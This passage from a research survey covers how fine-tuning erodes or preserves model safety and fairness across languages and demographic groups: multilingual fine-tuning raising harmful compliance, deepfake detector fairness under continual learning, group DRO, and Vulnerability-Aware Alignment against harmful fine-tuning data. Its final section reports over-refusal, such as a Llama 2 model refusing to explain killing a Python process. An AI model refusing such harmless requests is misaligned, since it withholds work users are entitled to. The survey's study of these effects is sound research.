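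Results from other models suggest that the languages with the least data don't always lose most. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version and on the English original. They tested each model on harmful requests in English and in the language of its training data. In the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, compliance with harmful requests in the training language rose more for languages that are common online (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70, respectively). The other four models showed no significant relationship.

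One reason may be that models have less safety behaviour to lose in rarer languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models were already less likely to refuse harmful requests in languages with less training data, although they still answered harmless ones. Poor translations may also have affected the results for Irish, the rarest language in Hawkins and colleagues' study. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

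A small amount of untargeted replay largely reversed the rise in flagged Korean answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed in 47 of the original model's own refusals, each copied five times. Only 13 of the 47 were in Korean, whereas a scheme guided by the guard's figures for the three training languages would have chosen about 33. The flagged share of Korean answers still fell to between 6.2% and 8.9%, close to the original 5.2%. The model also refused more harmless requests, a side effect that *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports when engineers add too many safety examples. No human checked the repaired model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may come from how the guard scores explicit refusals.

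## What average accuracy hid in deepfake detectors

The uneven losses in the safety experiments came to light because the researchers scored each group or language separately. An overall score dilutes such losses, because it weights each group by its size:

overall change = Σ (group's share of the test data × change in the group's accuracy)

If a group with 2% of the test examples loses 40 points of accuracy and every other group gains 1 point, overall accuracy rises by 0.18 points. The small group would have to lose more than 49 points before overall accuracy fell.

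Weighting all groups equally can still hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose the test data consists of 50 equally large groups, and one loses 40 points of accuracy while the other 49 gain 1 point each. Both the ordinary average and the equally weighted average rise by 0.18 points. To find the loss, researchers have to look at each group separately, or at least at the worst of them.

### Noise in small groups

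Scores for small groups are unreliable, however. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and researchers test it on n examples, the typical random error in the score, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, 100 examples give a standard error of 4 points. Getting it down to 1 point takes 1,600 examples.

Picking the worst group makes the sampling error larger. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and researchers test it on 100 examples per group. On average, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74%, and the gap between the highest and lowest will be about 12 points. With 25 examples per group, the expected gap is about 25 points. Worst-group forgetting and the largest biased forgetting have the same weakness. One remedy is to find the worst group with half the test data and measure its loss with the other half.

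Testing the old and new models on the same examples also reduces noise, because only the answers that change contribute to it. If 8 of a group's 100 answers go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right, the standard error of that 8-point loss is 2.7 points. With a separate set of 100 examples for each model, the standard error would be about 6 points.

### Answers that change beneath a stable average

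Harmon and colleagues based their measure of forgetting on changes to individual answers. They argue that forgetting one fact doesn't "average out" when the model recalls another. The change in average accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. If both shares are 10%, average accuracy stays the same even though the model has gone from right to wrong on a tenth of all questions.

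To allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the researchers subtract the changes that guessing alone would produce:

expected right-to-wrong changes = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. With four options and 80% accuracy both before and after, guessing accounts for 1.3 points, which would leave 8.7 of the 10.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with their versions from before the latest round of training, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many maths answers went from wrong to right. In an average over all the questions, the maths gains would offset the cultural losses.

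Some of the apparent forgetting may not be real. The models chose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model could answer differently the second time. If it had a 70% chance of getting each question right, 21% of its answers would go from right to wrong between two runs, and the correction for guessing on a four-option test would remove only 3 of those 21 percentage points. Some models trained on code also answered with a number when the test expected a letter, which counted as an error.

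Counting individual answers stops gains from cancelling losses, but a small group's losses can still look minor as a share of the total. In the opening example, the small group's 40-point loss could amount to only 0.8% of all answers, which looks harmless unless the answers are sorted by group. Accuracy also doesn't cover everything a model can lose. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of models with up to 80 billion parameters, found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in knowledge.

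### Eleven datasets of fake faces

The most detailed study of how forgetting affects demographic groups concerns deepfake detectors, programs that judge whether a picture of a face is real or AI-generated. New generators keep appearing, so developers must keep training detectors on new fakes, and the detectors then get worse at spotting the old ones. The field of continual learning develops methods to limit this forgetting.

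In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 11 datasets in order of release, from FaceForensics++ in January 2019 to a set of Stable Diffusion images in September 2023. The detector was ViT-B/16, an image model already trained to classify ordinary photographs. Most of the faces came from AI-Face, a public collection with labels for gender, five age groups and ten skin tones. The researchers trained the detector using only the labels "real" and "fake", and used the demographic labels only to test it.

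They compared six continual-learning methods, running each five times:

- EWC penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier data.
- DER++ and GradMatch replay images from a memory with room for 3,000. DER++ also trains the detector to reproduce its earlier outputs on those images. GradMatch fills the memory with images whose combined effect on training resembles that of the full data.
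- S-Prompts, PINA and SOYO leave the main model fixed and learn a small set of extra parameters for each dataset. When a new image arrives, they estimate which dataset it most resembles and use the matching parameters.

For comparison, Das and colleagues also trained one detector with no protection against forgetting and another on all the data accumulated so far.

### Four measures of unfairness

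The researchers used four measures, each of which is zero when the groups fare equally:

- Demographic parity is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of faces that the detector calls fake.
- Equal opportunity takes the share of fakes the detector catches in each group, and averages how far the groups' rates lie from the overall rate.
- Equalised odds does the same but also adds each group's difference in false alarms, real faces that the detector calls fake.
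- Overall accuracy equality is the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

The measures can conflict sharply. A detector that called every face fake would score zero, the best possible result, on the first three because it would treat all groups alike. It would also be 83% accurate on the first test set, where 21,233 of the 25,608 images are fake. A perfect detector would violate demographic parity if one group's images included a higher share of fakes than another's.

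### The gaps in accuracy

Several methods did well on average accuracy. After training on the last dataset, the DER++ and GradMatch detectors averaged about 88% over all 11 test sets, and the SOYO detector averaged about 93%. Training on all the accumulated data gave about 99%.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group accuracy. It covers only the first test set, measured after training on all 11 datasets.

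| | Skin tone | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first dataset only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| All accumulated data | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| No protection | 41.4 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| EWC | 45.7 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| DER++ (replay) | 28.8 | 21.5 | 2.9 |
| GradMatch (replay) | 23.1 | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| S-Prompts | 28.6 | 16.6 | 1.9 |
| PINA | 53.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| SOYO | 54.7 | 13.7 | 1.2 |

SOYO had the highest average accuracy but also the widest skin-tone gap, at 54.7 points. No group can score above 100%, so its accuracy on the worst-served skin tone averaged at most 45.3%. Its overall accuracy on this test set was still above 90%, so that tone can't have made up more than about 18% of the images. Das and colleagues report that the deterioration was greatest for two light tones and the darkest one.

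On the other three measures, SOYO performed more equally across skin tones than the unprotected detector did. Equal opportunity and equalised odds average over all ten tones, so very poor performance on one or two tones affects them much less than it affects the accuracy gap.

Noise probably widened some of the gaps. The first test set has 4,375 real faces, so a skin tone with 1% of them would have only 44. FaceForensics++ consists of video frames, so the images of a rare tone may show only a handful of people. Averaging five training runs doesn't remove this noise, because every run used the same test images. Still, noise alone can't easily explain a gap of 50 points or more unless the smallest groups were tiny.

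Both replay methods had narrower skin-tone gaps than the unprotected detector, but the gaps were still three to four times as wide as at the start. The age gap was wider with replay, at about 22 points with either method compared with 10.4 without protection. The standard deviation across runs was 6.0 points for DER++ and 9.0 for GradMatch, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the wider age gap.

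But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that replay harmed children or older people. The unprotected detector had lost more than 50 points on this test set, so its accuracy was below 50%. With a gap of 10.4 points, no age group can have scored much above 60%. The replay detectors forgot less overall, so replay probably helped most age groups, and perhaps all of them, though unevenly. Replay was also slightly fairer on age when measured by equalised odds.

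The unevenness also appeared beyond the first test set and on data that the detector had forgotten less. With DER++, the age gap grew most on the third test set, where accuracy had fallen by only about 6 points. Skin-tone fairness also worsened substantially on the fourth and sixth sets, where accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points. SOYO did much better on later data, and after the seventh test set almost all of its changes in fairness were smaller than 2.5 points.

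### Why earlier studies were more hopeful

Das and colleagues say their results challenge three earlier studies, which found that continual learning could make models fairer. Those studies differ in how groups were introduced during training and in what the methods were meant to protect.

Churamani, Kara and Gunes (2021), in *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias*, trained models to recognise facial expressions in one demographic group at a time, such as men first and then women. In that example, a model that forgets the earlier data becomes less accurate on men, so a method that limits forgetting will usually also narrow the accuracy gap between groups. Das and colleagues object that real data doesn't, and shouldn't, arrive sorted by group. In the deepfake experiment, every dataset contained a mixture of people.

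Churamani and colleagues calculated a fairness score by dividing the lowest group's accuracy by the highest group's, so a score of 1 means all groups have the same accuracy. The table shows some of their results for gender, with accuracy in per cent.

| | Men | Women | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.6 | 73.0 | 0.816 |
| All data at once | 72.4 | 75.9 | 0.954 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 73.9 | 73.9 | 0.999 |
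| Random replay | 73.8 | 79.9 | 0.923 |

Synaptic Intelligence, like EWC, penalises changes to important parameters. Random replay had the lowest fairness score of the five continual-learning methods compared, yet its results were practically the same as Synaptic Intelligence's for men and 6 points better for women. A fairness score based on a gap or ratio can fall simply because results improve for one group.

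In another experiment, Churamani and colleagues trained models to detect movements of facial muscles, one racial group at a time. Random replay was the fairest method. Without protection, accuracy was lowest for black people, at 65.4%, and random replay raised it to 76.3%. But the roughly 150,000 video frames showed only 41 people. Latino people appeared in 10.6% of the frames, which would be about four people if everyone appeared equally often. A difference between groups this small may come from a few individuals.

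Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025), in *BM-CL*, made fairness an explicit goal. They first trained an image classifier normally and sorted the groups into those with above-average accuracy and those without. Then they trained it again on the same data with

total loss = fairness loss + λ · forgetting penalty

The fairness loss gave extra weight to the weaker groups. The researchers calculated the forgetting penalty only from the stronger groups, using either EWC or a method that keeps the model's new predictions close to its old ones. They report that results improved for the worst-served groups and did not get worse for the others.

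Both studies used EWC, but for different purposes. Mansilla and colleagues knew each image's group and used EWC to preserve performance on the stronger groups while another part of the training helped the weaker ones. Das and colleagues used it without group labels to preserve performance on the old data as a whole. The two results are compatible because EWC protects the parameters its users measure as important, and those that matter for the average image may not be the ones that matter for a small group. Mansilla and colleagues did not replay earlier data, so their success doesn't show that replay would have the same effect.

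Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, adding two or three diseases at each of five stages. They measured the share of sick patients the model correctly identified in each group. On one of their two datasets, training on all the diseases at once left a gap of 14.8 points between patients under 20 and those over 60. The best continual-learning method, which uses the old model to label the old diseases in new images, left a gap of 6.1 points.

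That is a real reduction in inequality, but the model was also less accurate, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.78 for training on everything at once. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model with no protection had the smallest age gap, 1.4 points, but an AUC of only 0.55, so Ceccon and colleagues left it out of their fairness analysis. They also left out plain replay, which reached only 0.60, because the replayed images carried labels that conflicted with those of the new stage.

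Averaging may have hidden some inequality here too. Ceccon and colleagues subtracted one group's detection rate from the other's for each disease, then averaged the results. If a model detected one disease 10 points more often in men and another 10 points more often in women, the average gap would be zero. The method with the smallest average gender gap on the first X-ray dataset, 0.1 points, had a gap of 0.3 points on the second. Its gaps for particular diseases could still have been larger on either dataset.

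Their conclusions are also more cautious than the dispute suggests. Ceccon and colleagues stress how unpredictable fairness becomes when a model learns in stages. With one method, the gap in favour of men was much larger than when the model learned all the diseases together. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) likewise found that typical methods can carry a bias from one dataset forward to later tasks and back to earlier ones.

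### What the replay memory contained

Das and colleagues suspected that small groups fared worse because the methods gave them less protection. For replay, they checked which faces were in GradMatch's memory after each dataset. Each group's share of the memory closely matched its share of all the training data so far, so a group with 1% of the data would have about 30 of the 3,000 places.

The number of images from any one dataset can be much smaller. DER++ normally fills its memory by giving every image seen so far the same chance of being kept. The first dataset, FaceForensics++, supplied about 91,000 of the 1.4 million training images, so an exactly proportional memory would hold about 190 of its images by the end of training. If a skin tone made up 1% of those, the memory would hold about two images of it. The detector would have to rely on those two, and on whatever carried over from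 other images, to preserve what it had learned about that tone in FaceForensics++.

This could explain the age gaps. Children and older people were scarce in the data, so replay may have restored accuracy mainly for the age groups in between. Without replay, the detector did badly on everyone, which kept the gap small.

A group's share of the training data only partly explained how often SOYO chose the right set of parameters for its images. SOYO chose correctly for 50% to 60% of images with the three lightest skin tones and for fewer than half of those with the three darkest, although the darker tones had more training data. It chose correctly as often for children as for adults, even though children were as scarce in the data as older people.

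EWC showed a similar mismatch. Das and colleagues measured how closely the parameters important for each group resembled those important for the whole dataset. A closer resemblance should mean better protection. Women with dark skin, about 12% of the training data, scored higher than women with medium skin, about 34%.

These results are good evidence that under-representation alone doesn't determine which groups lose accuracy under SOYO or EWC. The evidence against that explanation is weaker for replay, because small groups did get fewer places in the memory. Das and colleagues did not test whether changing a group's share of the memory would change how much accuracy that group lost.

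A replay memory doesn't need to have the same mix of examples as the data. In *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, Capitani et al. (2025) balanced the memory using the model's confidence in each example, without knowing which group anyone belonged to. They report that this made the model more resistant to misleading correlations in the data.

None of the replay methods in the deepfake, facial-expression or X-ray studies targeted the most-damaged data. GradMatch chose images that represented the full data, and the others replayed stored images regardless of which ones the model had forgotten. So the results show how unevenly ordinary replay can protect groups, but not whether targeting damaged data would do better or worse.

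A damage-led scheme could replay more pictures of the skin tones that had lost the most accuracy, unless they were grouped with others in larger bins. A small memory would limit the scheme further. If it held only two pictures of a group, the scheme could replay them more often, but the detector might memorise them. Mix-cd needs the full old data, which developers of face-recognition or medical systems may not have permission to keep.

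## Sampling designed to protect the weaker group

The replay methods in the deepfake experiments did not account for each group's performance. Other training schemes measure it during training and put more emphasis on the worst-performing group. Most of them change how a model learns new material rather than which old examples it replays, but like damage-led replay, they require choosing how much of a limited amount of training to devote to that group.

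### Finding the vulnerable examples

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, describes a method (VAA) meant to protect a model's safety behaviour before a customer fine-tunes the model on data that may include harmful examples. VAA changes how developers sample data during safety training and uses no replay during the later fine-tuning.

To find out which safety examples a model was likely to forget, the researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, with 10% harmful data mixed in. They checked the model's answer to every safety prompt at intervals and counted how often a previously safe answer had become harmful. They classed an example as vulnerable if this happened at least once, no matter how often, and as invulnerable if it never did.

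The trial is useful only if the same examples are vulnerable whatever data the customer brings. Chen, Han and colleagues found that the sets of forgotten examples overlapped substantially across three tasks, which were judging film reviews, sorting news stories and solving maths problems. The sets also overlapped when harmful data made up 0%, 10% or 20% of the film-review data, although the model forgot about twice as many examples when any harmful data was present.

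The vulnerable group was smaller than the invulnerable one. The researchers argue that the larger group dominates the parameter changes in ordinary training, so the model learns the smaller group less thoroughly. But they defined the groups by what happened in the trial, so the difference in size shows only that most examples survived it, not that the vulnerable ones concern rare topics or small groups of people.

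### Minimising the worst group's loss

VAA builds on group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives a large group more influence than a small one. Group DRO instead looks for the model that solves

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

where Lᵢ is the average loss of group i and m is the number of groups. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the data. One model has a loss of 2.0 on the minority and 0.2 on the majority, and another has losses of 0.6 and 0.5. Ordinary training prefers the first model, whose average loss is 0.29 compared with 0.51. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst loss is 0.6 instead of 2.0.

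Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher current loss, whatever the cause. A group on which the base model already performed poorly can therefore be weighted most heavily, whereas mix-cd does not count errors that the base model was already making.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested group DRO on three datasets with very small groups. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds against a land background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 1,387 of 162,770 show blond men. The third dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences and was also used in the mix-cd experiments. Its smallest group, 0.7% of the examples, consists of pairs in which the second sentence contains a negative word such as "never" and follows from the first. Sorting the data by label and genre, as mix-cd does, would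 have spread these examples thinly across much larger bins.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

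With full training, group DRO did not improve accuracy for the worst group in CelebA and improved it very little in MNLI. The models had almost memorised their training data, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had no high-loss group to correct. Stopping early prevented this, raising the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 47 points compared with ordinary training and reducing average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

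A damage-led scheme with a small replay memory could have the same problem, because it would measure no damage on stored examples that the model had memorised. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that engineers choose. A group with 100 examples then gets an addition ten times as large as one with 10,000, so the smaller group keeps some weight in training after its training loss has fallen.

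### How the sampler shifts towards a group

VAA turns group DRO into a sampling rule, using an algorithm called EXP3:

1. Give each group the same chance of being drawn, qᵢ = 1/m. VAA has two groups, so each starts at 50%.
2. Draw a group according to these chances, and draw training examples from it.
3. Calculate the group's score, fᵢ = (1 − λ) · (current loss) + λ · (loss after a small, damaging change to the parameters). The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the score comes to depend on how easily later fine-tuning could disturb what the model has learned.
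4. Divide the score by the group's chance of being drawn, which gives rᵢ = fᵢ / qᵢ.
5. Multiply qᵢ by exp(η · rᵢ), where η is a step size, and rescale all the chances so that they add up to one.
6. Train the model to lower fᵢ, then return to step 2.

The division in step 4 corrects for how rarely the program draws some groups. Suppose the vulnerable group has a score of 0.9 and a 10% chance of being drawn, the other group has a score of 0.3 and a 90% chance, and η is 0.1. The table shows the vulnerable group's chance of being drawn after one step.

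| | If the program draws the vulnerable group | If it draws the other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 21.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Without the division | 10.8% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Without the division, the vulnerable group's chance of being drawn falls on average, even though its score is three times as high, because the other group gains less from each draw but is drawn nine times as often. The division offsets this difference in the number of draws, so the chance shifts towards the group with the higher score.

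The corrected score equals the true one on average, but it varies widely because it is usually zero and occasionally very large. Its variance is f²(1/q − 1), where f is the true score and q is the group's chance of being drawn. The standard deviation is three times the true score when that chance is 10%, and about ten times when it is 1%. In the example, if the vulnerable group's chance had fallen to 1%, a single draw would raise it to 99%.

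Plain EXP3 works well on average, but its variance can grow with the square of the number of steps, which made its performance hard to judge from individual runs. The experiments in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) therefore used a steadier variant, EXP3P.

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team from mix-cd's, reduce the variance in other ways in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*. Their sampler penalises groups with low loss instead of rewarding those with high loss. It scales losses to lie between 0 and 1 and uses 1 minus the loss as the penalty. A group gets no penalty when it isn't drawn, so its chance of being drawn rises until the next draw from it. In the example, the vulnerable group's chance would move to 9.1% after a draw from it and 10.7% after a draw from the other group.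 The average is 10.6%, and neither draw causes a sudden jump.

When the program can sample only one group per round, it also adds a small constant to that group's chance of being drawn before dividing the penalty by it. This makes the estimated penalty for a rarely drawn group slightly too low, which favours that group. In VAA's version, which rewards high loss, the same constant would put a rarely drawn group at a disadvantage by making its estimated reward too low.

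When the program can sample several groups per round, it draws one according to the groups' current probabilities and the rest with equal probability. With 50 groups and 10 draws, a group whose chance was 1% now has a 19% chance of being sampled in a round, so the correction multiplies its measurement by about 5 instead of 100. This resembles the guaranteed minimum of draws that would help small bins under mix-cd. Bai, Yu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of groups sampled per round grows, though reaching a given accuracy takes about the same total number of examples. Their proof assumes that the losses are convex (roughly bowl-shaped), which isn't true of neural networks.

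Mix-cd needs no such correction, because it divides the number of damaged examples drawn from a bin by the total number drawn from it. But this estimate can reach zero, and mix-cd then stops sampling from that bin. In VAA, a group's chance of being sampled can become tiny but never zero. With only two groups, engineers could also measure both at every step and skip the correction, though this would take more computation.

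### Training only on the vulnerable group

Chen, Han and colleagues compared several ways of sampling 2,000 safety examples for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 90% of them film reviews and 10% harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen malicious instructions that a separate moderation model classified as harmful.

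| Sampling of the safety data | Harmful score | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (VAA) | 20.00 | 91.00 |
| VAA without groups | 26.42 | 90.08 |
| Inverse frequency | 28.64 | 90.35 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 | 90.15 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 | 91.20 |

Training only on the vulnerable group worked better than training only on the invulnerable one, but its harmful score was 9 points higher than with adaptive sampling. It also did worse than VAA without groups, probably because the model no longer saw most of the safety data.

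Inverse-frequency sampling gives the smaller group a fixed boost, and it too did worse than sampling without groups. If a fifth of the examples were vulnerable, weighting single examples this way would give them half the draws, and weighting whole groups would give them 80%. The rule corrects only for group size, but Das and colleagues found that size alone didn't explain which groups a deepfake detector performed poorly on. The adaptive sampler can reduce a group's share of the draws once the model has learned that group.

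The researchers tested each model on 1,000 instructions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The small gap between inverse frequency and vulnerable-only sampling may be due to chance, but the adaptive method's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test instructions. The table doesn't include the spread across training runs, so that lead could still come from a lucky run.

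Across four other tasks, VAA also had a lower average harmful score than ordinary safety training, 24.8 compared with 34.5, and slightly higher average accuracy on the new tasks. When the film-review data contained nothing harmful, the score was 12.4 compared with 23.1. Training with VAA took about one and a half times as much computation.

These results are evidence against devoting the whole budget to the damaged group. They are weaker evidence against milder prioritisation, such as that of mix-cd, which normally keeps replaying every bin in which it finds some damage. The harmful score is also an average over all the test instructions, so it doesn't show whether the vulnerable group caught up, or whether the model became safer for each group of people that harmful answers might target.

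### Weights for a chosen measure of fairness

Engineers can also protect a group by changing how much each new example counts. Park, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, trained models on new classes in several steps, replaying a few stored examples of the old ones. Their method, FSW, gives each new example a weight between 0 and 1, lowering the weight of examples that would widen the gap between groups.

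FSW predicts the effect of the new examples from gradients:

predicted loss of group G ≈ current loss of G − α · (g_G · g_new)

Here g_G is the group's average gradient, g_new is the weighted average gradient of the new examples, and α is a step size. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the group's loss rises. An example therefore makes the model less fair if it lowers the loss of a well-served group while raising the loss of a badly served one.

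Suppose group A has a loss of 0.5 and group B a loss of 0.7. One batch of new examples would lower A's loss by 0.04 and raise B's by 0.10. A second batch would raise A's by 0.02 and lower B's by 0.02. If both batches count fully, the gap between the groups grows from 0.20 to 0.30. If only the second counts, the gap shrinks to 0.16. But the model may need the first batch to learn the new class, so the program chooses the weights that minimise

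unfairness + λ · (predicted loss on the new classes)

where λ sets how much learning the new classes matters. Engineers choose the measure of unfairness: unequal error rates between classes, equalised odds or demographic parity. Each predicted loss changes in a straight line as the weights change, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best weights. The program recalculates them before each pass through the data. In practice most weights came out close to 0 or 1, which means that FSW largely ignored many of the new examples.

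The table compares FSW with the most accurate competing continual-learning method on each dataset. Accuracy is in per cent and the fairness gap is in percentage points. For the first two datasets, the groups are the classes, and the gap is the average difference between a class's error rate and the overall error rate. For the other two, the gap is the average difference in accuracy between groups within a class.

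| Dataset | Groups | FSW: accuracy | FSW: gap | Most accurate alternative: accuracy | Most accurate alternative: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Digits | 92.5 | 3.2 | 92.9 | 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Types of clothing | 82.4 | 3.9 | 85.2 | 4.7 |
| Biased MNIST (coloured digits) | Background colours | 90.9 | 11.9 | 91.6 | 14.0 |
| Drug consumption | Genders | 40.6 | 7.7 | 44.4 | 19.0 |

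FSW had a smaller gap each time and was slightly less accurate. The drug data is the only demographic case in the table and has just 1,300 records. An earlier fairness method, FaIRL, had an even smaller gap on that data, 6.0 points, but its accuracy was only 35.4%.

Part of FSW's advantage came from something other than the weights. When Park and colleagues gave every new example equal weight and left the rest of the method unchanged, the gap on MNIST rose from 3.2 to 5.1 points. On Biased MNIST it rose only from 11.9 to 12.6, which could be chance.

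The researchers also considered choosing replay examples with fairness in mind. They report that selecting representative and varied examples gave better accuracy and fairness, but they settled on random selection, with 32 stored examples for each group. Their improvement over equal weights therefore came from limiting the harm done by new data. Engineers could combine this approach with replay aimed at the most-damaged data.

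### Replaying posts that a model classifies badly

Of these schemes, the closest to damage-led replay with demographic groups comes from hate-speech detection. In *HateDebias* (2024), Lin, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on English Twitter posts in four stages. Each stage aimed to reduce bias related to one attribute of the people who wrote the posts: age, country, gender or ethnicity. Before each new stage, the researchers selected from the earlier stages the 5% or 10% of posts for which the model gave the correct label the lowest probability. They reasoned that the model treats a group badly if the group has many such posts.

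Like SuRe, the scheme ranks old examples by their current loss. It doesn't use the authors' attributes to choose what to replay.

The researchers measured bias as the difference between two groups in the share of harmless posts that the model flagged as hateful, averaged over the four attributes. They combined each kind of replay with two training methods that are also designed to reduce bias directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent and bias in percentage points.

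| | Ordinary replay: accuracy | Ordinary replay: bias | Low-probability replay: accuracy | Low-probability replay: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With contrastive learning | 87.2 | 6.3 | 83.7 | 5.3 |
| With adversarial training | 87.2 | 6.2 | 85.7 | 5.7 |

Replaying the badly classified posts reduced bias. With contrastive learning, the gap narrowed for all four attributes. With adversarial training, it narrowed for all except age, which barely changed. This is some evidence that replay aimed at weak spots doesn't make a model more biased, but accuracy also fell, by 3.5 and 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues report only the gaps between groups, not each group's own rate, so the model may have flagged fewer harmless posts from the worse-treated group or more from the other.

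### Changing the weights or changing the data

*HateDebias* changed which examples the model saw, and FSW changed how much each one counted. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) compared these two approaches in teaching a model housing law. Its groups are the parts of each text (the answer to a legal question, the citation and the surrounding prose), not people or kinds of example. Ordinary fine-tuning counts every token equally, so citations received 81% of the weight in the loss and answers only 5%. One version of the paper's method gives each part a third of the weight.

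To get a similar balance by changing the data, the researchers excluded most citations from the loss, then mixed some complete examples back in. They call this replay, although the complete examples came from the same legal texts, not from the model's earlier training. Citations made up 31% of the tokens that counted toward the loss. The first column below shows how well the model learned the new answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second shows how often it picked the right citation from ten options for places whose laws were not in the training data.

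| | Learning new answers | Citations outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.560 | 75.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.652 | 58.3% |
| Replay | 0.690 | 78.3% |
| Group weighting | 0.760 | 60.0% |

The model learned more with group weighting but retained its knowledge of citations better with replay. When the researchers replayed different examples on each pass to cover more citations, the model kept that knowledge but learned almost nothing new, with a score of 0.571.

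Part of group weighting's lead may come from larger training steps, since its gradients were initially about 2.6 times as large as those of ordinary fine-tuning. Heimann and Jacob lowered group weighting's learning rate to compensate, and its score fell to 0.682, slightly below replay's. Group weighting still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.09 when each method had its own best learning rate, but that test doesn't settle how group weighting compares with replay.

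The pair also tried a rule that, like group DRO, puts extra weight on the group with the highest loss. With the same three groups, this rule worked about as well as equal shares for teaching the housing answers. But in a test of correcting legal facts that a Qwen model had wrong, the rule did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The part of a text with the highest loss isn't always the part worth learning, so the advantage of adaptive sampling in VAA may not extend to every kind of group.

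### Missing and mistaken group labels

Most of these methods require knowing which group each example belongs to. The method from Sagawa and colleagues needs group labels for every training example, but not once the model is in use. FSW needs both the class and the sensitive attribute for new and stored examples. VAA gets its group labels from the trial run, so nobody has to record anything about people, but these groups may not match any that people care about.

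The trial's labels seem reusable. Chen, Han and colleagues sorted the examples using a Llama model, then used the same groups to train Qwen2.5. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5's harmful score was 22.1, compared with 33.1 after ordinary safety training. But they didn't train Qwen2.5 without groups, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the rest of the method.

Random grouping errors also had little effect on VAA. When the researchers swapped 10% of the examples between the vulnerable and invulnerable groups, the harmful score rose from 20.00 to 21.08, still well below the score of 26.42 without groups.

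Labeling mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. Heimann and Jacob asked a language model to mark the important numbers in legal texts, and it chose wrongly 29% of the time, often picking another plausible number. With those labels, group weighting worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. By contrast, corrupting 30% of the correct labels at random hardly changed the results.

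Errors in demographic labels are likely to follow a pattern too. *HateDebias* used software to infer age, gender and ethnicity from profile pictures. If such software more often mistakes darker-skinned women for men, for example, a sampler would use inaccurate estimates of the model's performance for both groups and give the extra training to the wrong one.

Missing labels can also remove people from the data. Lin and colleagues discarded every training post that lacked one of the four attributes, which left 23,276 of 59,179. This probably excluded authors with no recognisable face in their profile picture or no stated location. If those authors write differently from the rest, neither the replay scheme nor the bias score would show how the model treats them.

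## Safety replay and the refusal of harmless requests

Safety training can cause over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. If engineers replay mostly refusals to preserve safety training, the model may give fewer harmful answers but refuse more harmless requests.

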